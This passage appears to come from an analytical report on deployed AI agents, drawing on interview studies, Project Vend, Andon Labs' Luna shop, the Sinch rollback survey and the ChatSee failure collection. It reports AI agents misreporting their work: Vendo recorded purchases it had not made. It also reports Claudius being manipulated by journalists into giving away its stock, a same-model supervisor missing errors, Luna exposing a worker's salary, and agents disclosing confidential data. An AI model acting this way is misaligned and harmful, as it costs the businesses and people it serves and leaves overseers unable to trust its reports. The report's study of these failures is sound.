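Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the main steps in advance instead of letting the agent plan them. Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates software outages can read the live system but not change it, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to do. Other agents work in an isolated copy of the system, and their changes must pass rule-based checks before reaching the real one. In 52% of the surveyed systems, the main users are employees of the company that runs the agent. Some teams chose to start with employees because errors do less harm there and experts are close by.

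People also do most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on human reviewers and 52% used a language model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge rated its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

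Two teams with coding agents could check the agents' work by compiling and testing it, but most of the other teams had no quick automatic check. This fits the idea that feedback gives coding agents an advantage, although the interviews do not measure its size.

The sample favours agents that worked. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own contacts and at events for agent builders, and they excluded systems that were not in use, so a team that tried a sales agent and gave up would not be among the 86. The interviewed teams used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and builders may allow longer runs now.

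### What a reviewer hides

Frequent review can make an unreliable agent look reliable. The agent in the earlier example gets 95% of its steps right but completes 36% of 20-step tasks without review.

Now suppose a person reviews the work after every five steps. The agent gets 77% of five-step segments right. If the reviewer finds and corrects nine out of ten wrong segments, about 98% of segments end up right, and the agent and reviewer together complete 91% of tasks. If the reviewer corrects only half, they complete 62%.

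This agent would score 36% on a benchmark, but a company that counts finished tasks would record 91%. The difference comes from the reviewer's corrections, about 0.8 per task, which a company may never record. The reviewer also stops errors before later steps can reuse them, so deployments like these provide little evidence about how far errors would spread without review. They neither confirm nor contradict the steep declines that researchers found in long unsupervised runs.

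### An insurance agent and a sales agent

One of the interviewed teams runs an agent for the same job as χ-Bench's prior authorisation tasks, helping clinicians prepare requests and obtain an insurer's approval. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each step but cannot skip or reorder the steps.

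This design should help agents avoid leaving out required steps, as they often did in χ-Bench. But a fixed order does not help an agent that misjudges the medical evidence, which happened even more often there.

The team needed months to collect and label its test cases because medical data are rarely public. Once the agent is in use, the team learns about some mistakes only when a patient's approval comes late or somebody loses money. By then, a mistake may have affected many similar requests.

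Another team built an agent that helps salespeople with customer care. The team is one of the few that trained the model itself instead of only writing instructions for it.

Pan and colleagues do not give a success rate for either agent. The builders they interviewed judged agents mainly by time saved, and some reported that even an agent that takes minutes is ten times as fast as a person. Time savings don't show whether the insurance agent is more reliable than the agents in χ-Bench. Judging that would require knowing what share of requests the agent prepared without correction and the insurer approved, and how that compares with the same share for staff working alone.

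### Project Vend

A shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office provides a longer record of one agent at work. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, when the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, looked for products online and emailed Andon Labs for stock and physical help. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid.

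The shop did better in the second phase. According to Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with losses largely disappeared and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for keeping customer records, a web browser, a tool for setting reminders, and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering.

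Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying, so prices rose and customers waited longer, but the promises were more realistic. This is the same approach as the insurance agent's fixed sequence, and it can catch a wrong price before the order, payment and accounts depend on it.

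A second agent, Seymour Cash, served as chief executive and was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same model, which Anthropic thinks explains why they had the same blind spots. A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent it checks adds less protection than the human reviewer in the calculation above, because it tends to miss that agent's errors.

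One incident shows an error spreading. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee told Claudius that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", named after a colleague, Mihir, who had suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to reverse the appointment. In another case, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

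The improvement had several causes. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of haggling. People also had to approve purchases, stock the shelves and get the agents out of awkward situations, so the shop's profits were partly due to human help.

Determined customers could still ruin the business. Anthropic lent the setup to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, carries a journalist's account. The first version of the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of employees could write to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced that everything was free. In three weeks the agent gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation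 5, and lost more than $1,000. The journalists were trying to break it, so the result is weak evidence of what it would lose with ordinary customers.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying of the original machine that he did not think "humans can do much better". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the remark but gives no accounts to support it. The article also describes a test at Fortune magazine, where about 25 editors and reporters asked a newer agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel paper, the sort of trick that had worked on Claudius. But under dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It ordered everything at once the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

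The false notes resemble the wrong date in the Texas trip, but this time the agent repaired the damage before the deadline. The conditions resemble the χ-Bench test with 25 cases in one session, where agents opened many cases and finished few. Petersson says the agent does well with a single task but is overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

### A shop with a lease

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco, human employees and $100,000. Luna orders the goods, sets the prices and plans the shifts.

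Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that the shop had a little over $60,000 left after five months. It had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed for using Claude. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was "down $62,000" a month earlier. The two figures conflict unless one of the publications confused the money lost with the money left.

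Both figures give only a partial account of the shop's finances. If the balance fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000. Entrepreneur reports the rent as $7,500 a month, so five months' rent and the bill for Claude would come to $57,500, leaving only about $2,500 for wages and stock. Some costs were probably paid from elsewhere, so the true loss may be larger. A person running a new shop with this rent might also have lost money in the first five months, and nobody ran a second shop for comparison.

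Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Each approval was harmless by itself, but Luna did not check it against the others, much as TravelPlanner's agents chose bookings that were each affordable but together exceeded the budget. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it to look up the attendance policy it had written. Agents in the first Vending-Bench similarly wrote long notes and never read them again.

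### Three in four companies

The most widely quoted figure about deployed customer-service agents comes from a survey commissioned by Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations with a live agent had at some point shut one down or rolled it back to an earlier version or process. According to IT Brew's *AI customer communications agents have a governance problem*, the survey took place in January and covered executives directly responsible for their organisation's AI communications strategy.

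The survey had 2,527 respondents, of whom 62% (roughly 1,570 people) had an agent in production. Of those with an agent in production, 74% reported a rollback, which is about 46% of all respondents. The reasons, as shares of the same group, were exposure of customer data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%), the inability to trace what went wrong (16%) and other governance failures (4%). Data exposure was the most common reason, accounting for about 42% of the rollbacks.

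The survey counted organisations that had ever withdrawn an agent, not failed conversations. The published results do not give the number of agents each organisation ran, how long they had been live or how long they stayed offline. If an organisation runs three agents for two years, and each has a 2% chance per month of a problem serious enough for a rollback, the chance of at least one rollback is 1 − 0.98^72, or 77%. The survey result could therefore come from agents that each run for about four years between serious problems, or from agents that fail every week.

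Organisations that called their safeguards fully mature had a higher rate, 81%. Sinch suggests that they notice more failures because they monitor more closely. They may also have used more agents for longer, or have built the safeguards after an agent failed.

Rollback rates differed modestly between industries. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports 66% for technology, 69% for financial services and 85% for professional services, with healthcare one point above the average. This suggests that healthcare agents are not especially fragile, although healthcare organisations also moved the fewest pilots into production and may have deployed only their safest agents. Rates also varied with the respondent's role. Rollbacks were reported by 77% of technical leaders and 69% of business leaders, a gap as large as the one between technology companies and the average.

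Sinch argues that the real cause lies in communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in the organisation's AI deployment. Confidence is a poor measure of success here, because 75% of the confident organisations had rolled back an agent, about the same share as the others. The failures do not seem to have deterred companies, since ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in AI.

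The survey's findings do match the benchmark results on the disclosure of confidential information. In *CRMArena-Pro*, models with standard instructions almost never refused to reveal it, and in the survey, disclosure was the most common reason for a rollback. An agent can expose an address in a single reply, so this failure doesn't require a long task or a chain of errors.

### Ten thousand failures without a denominator

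ChatSee (2026) collected more than 10,000 failures of business AI systems, dating from 2023 to 2026. The company sells software that detects and classifies such failures. The largest category, at 31.1%, was cases that the system neither resolved nor passed to a person who could. For example, a bank customer reports suspicious activity and gets a polite reply, but no employee ever looks at the case. False statements made up less than 10% of the failures.

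The collection does not count successes, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and ChatSee warns against reading it as one. The lack of a count also limits what can be concluded from ChatSee's finding that failures in carrying out actions rose 62% from their spring 2024 level. If the 62% refers to the number of failures, and agents took three times as many actions over that period, the failure rate per action would have fallen by almost half.

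ChatSee's cases come from public incident reports, online communities, published agent trajectories, datasets and the company's own observations. People may report strange or embarrassing failures more readily than ordinary ones. ChatSee finds that healthcare failures tend to involve lost or mixed-up context and advice that depends on policy, while technology failures tend to involve actions and access rights. This could help developers decide what to test, but it does not show that either industry's agents fail more often.

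ChatSee's small share of false statements resembles the result in χ-Bench, but its published trajectories may include benchmark runs, which weakens the agreement. Sinch's respondents, by contrast, blamed false statements or brand risk for about 30% of their rollbacks. Both results could be right, since a company may switch off an agent that tells a customer something false but leave one running that fails to solve the customer's problem without anyone noticing.
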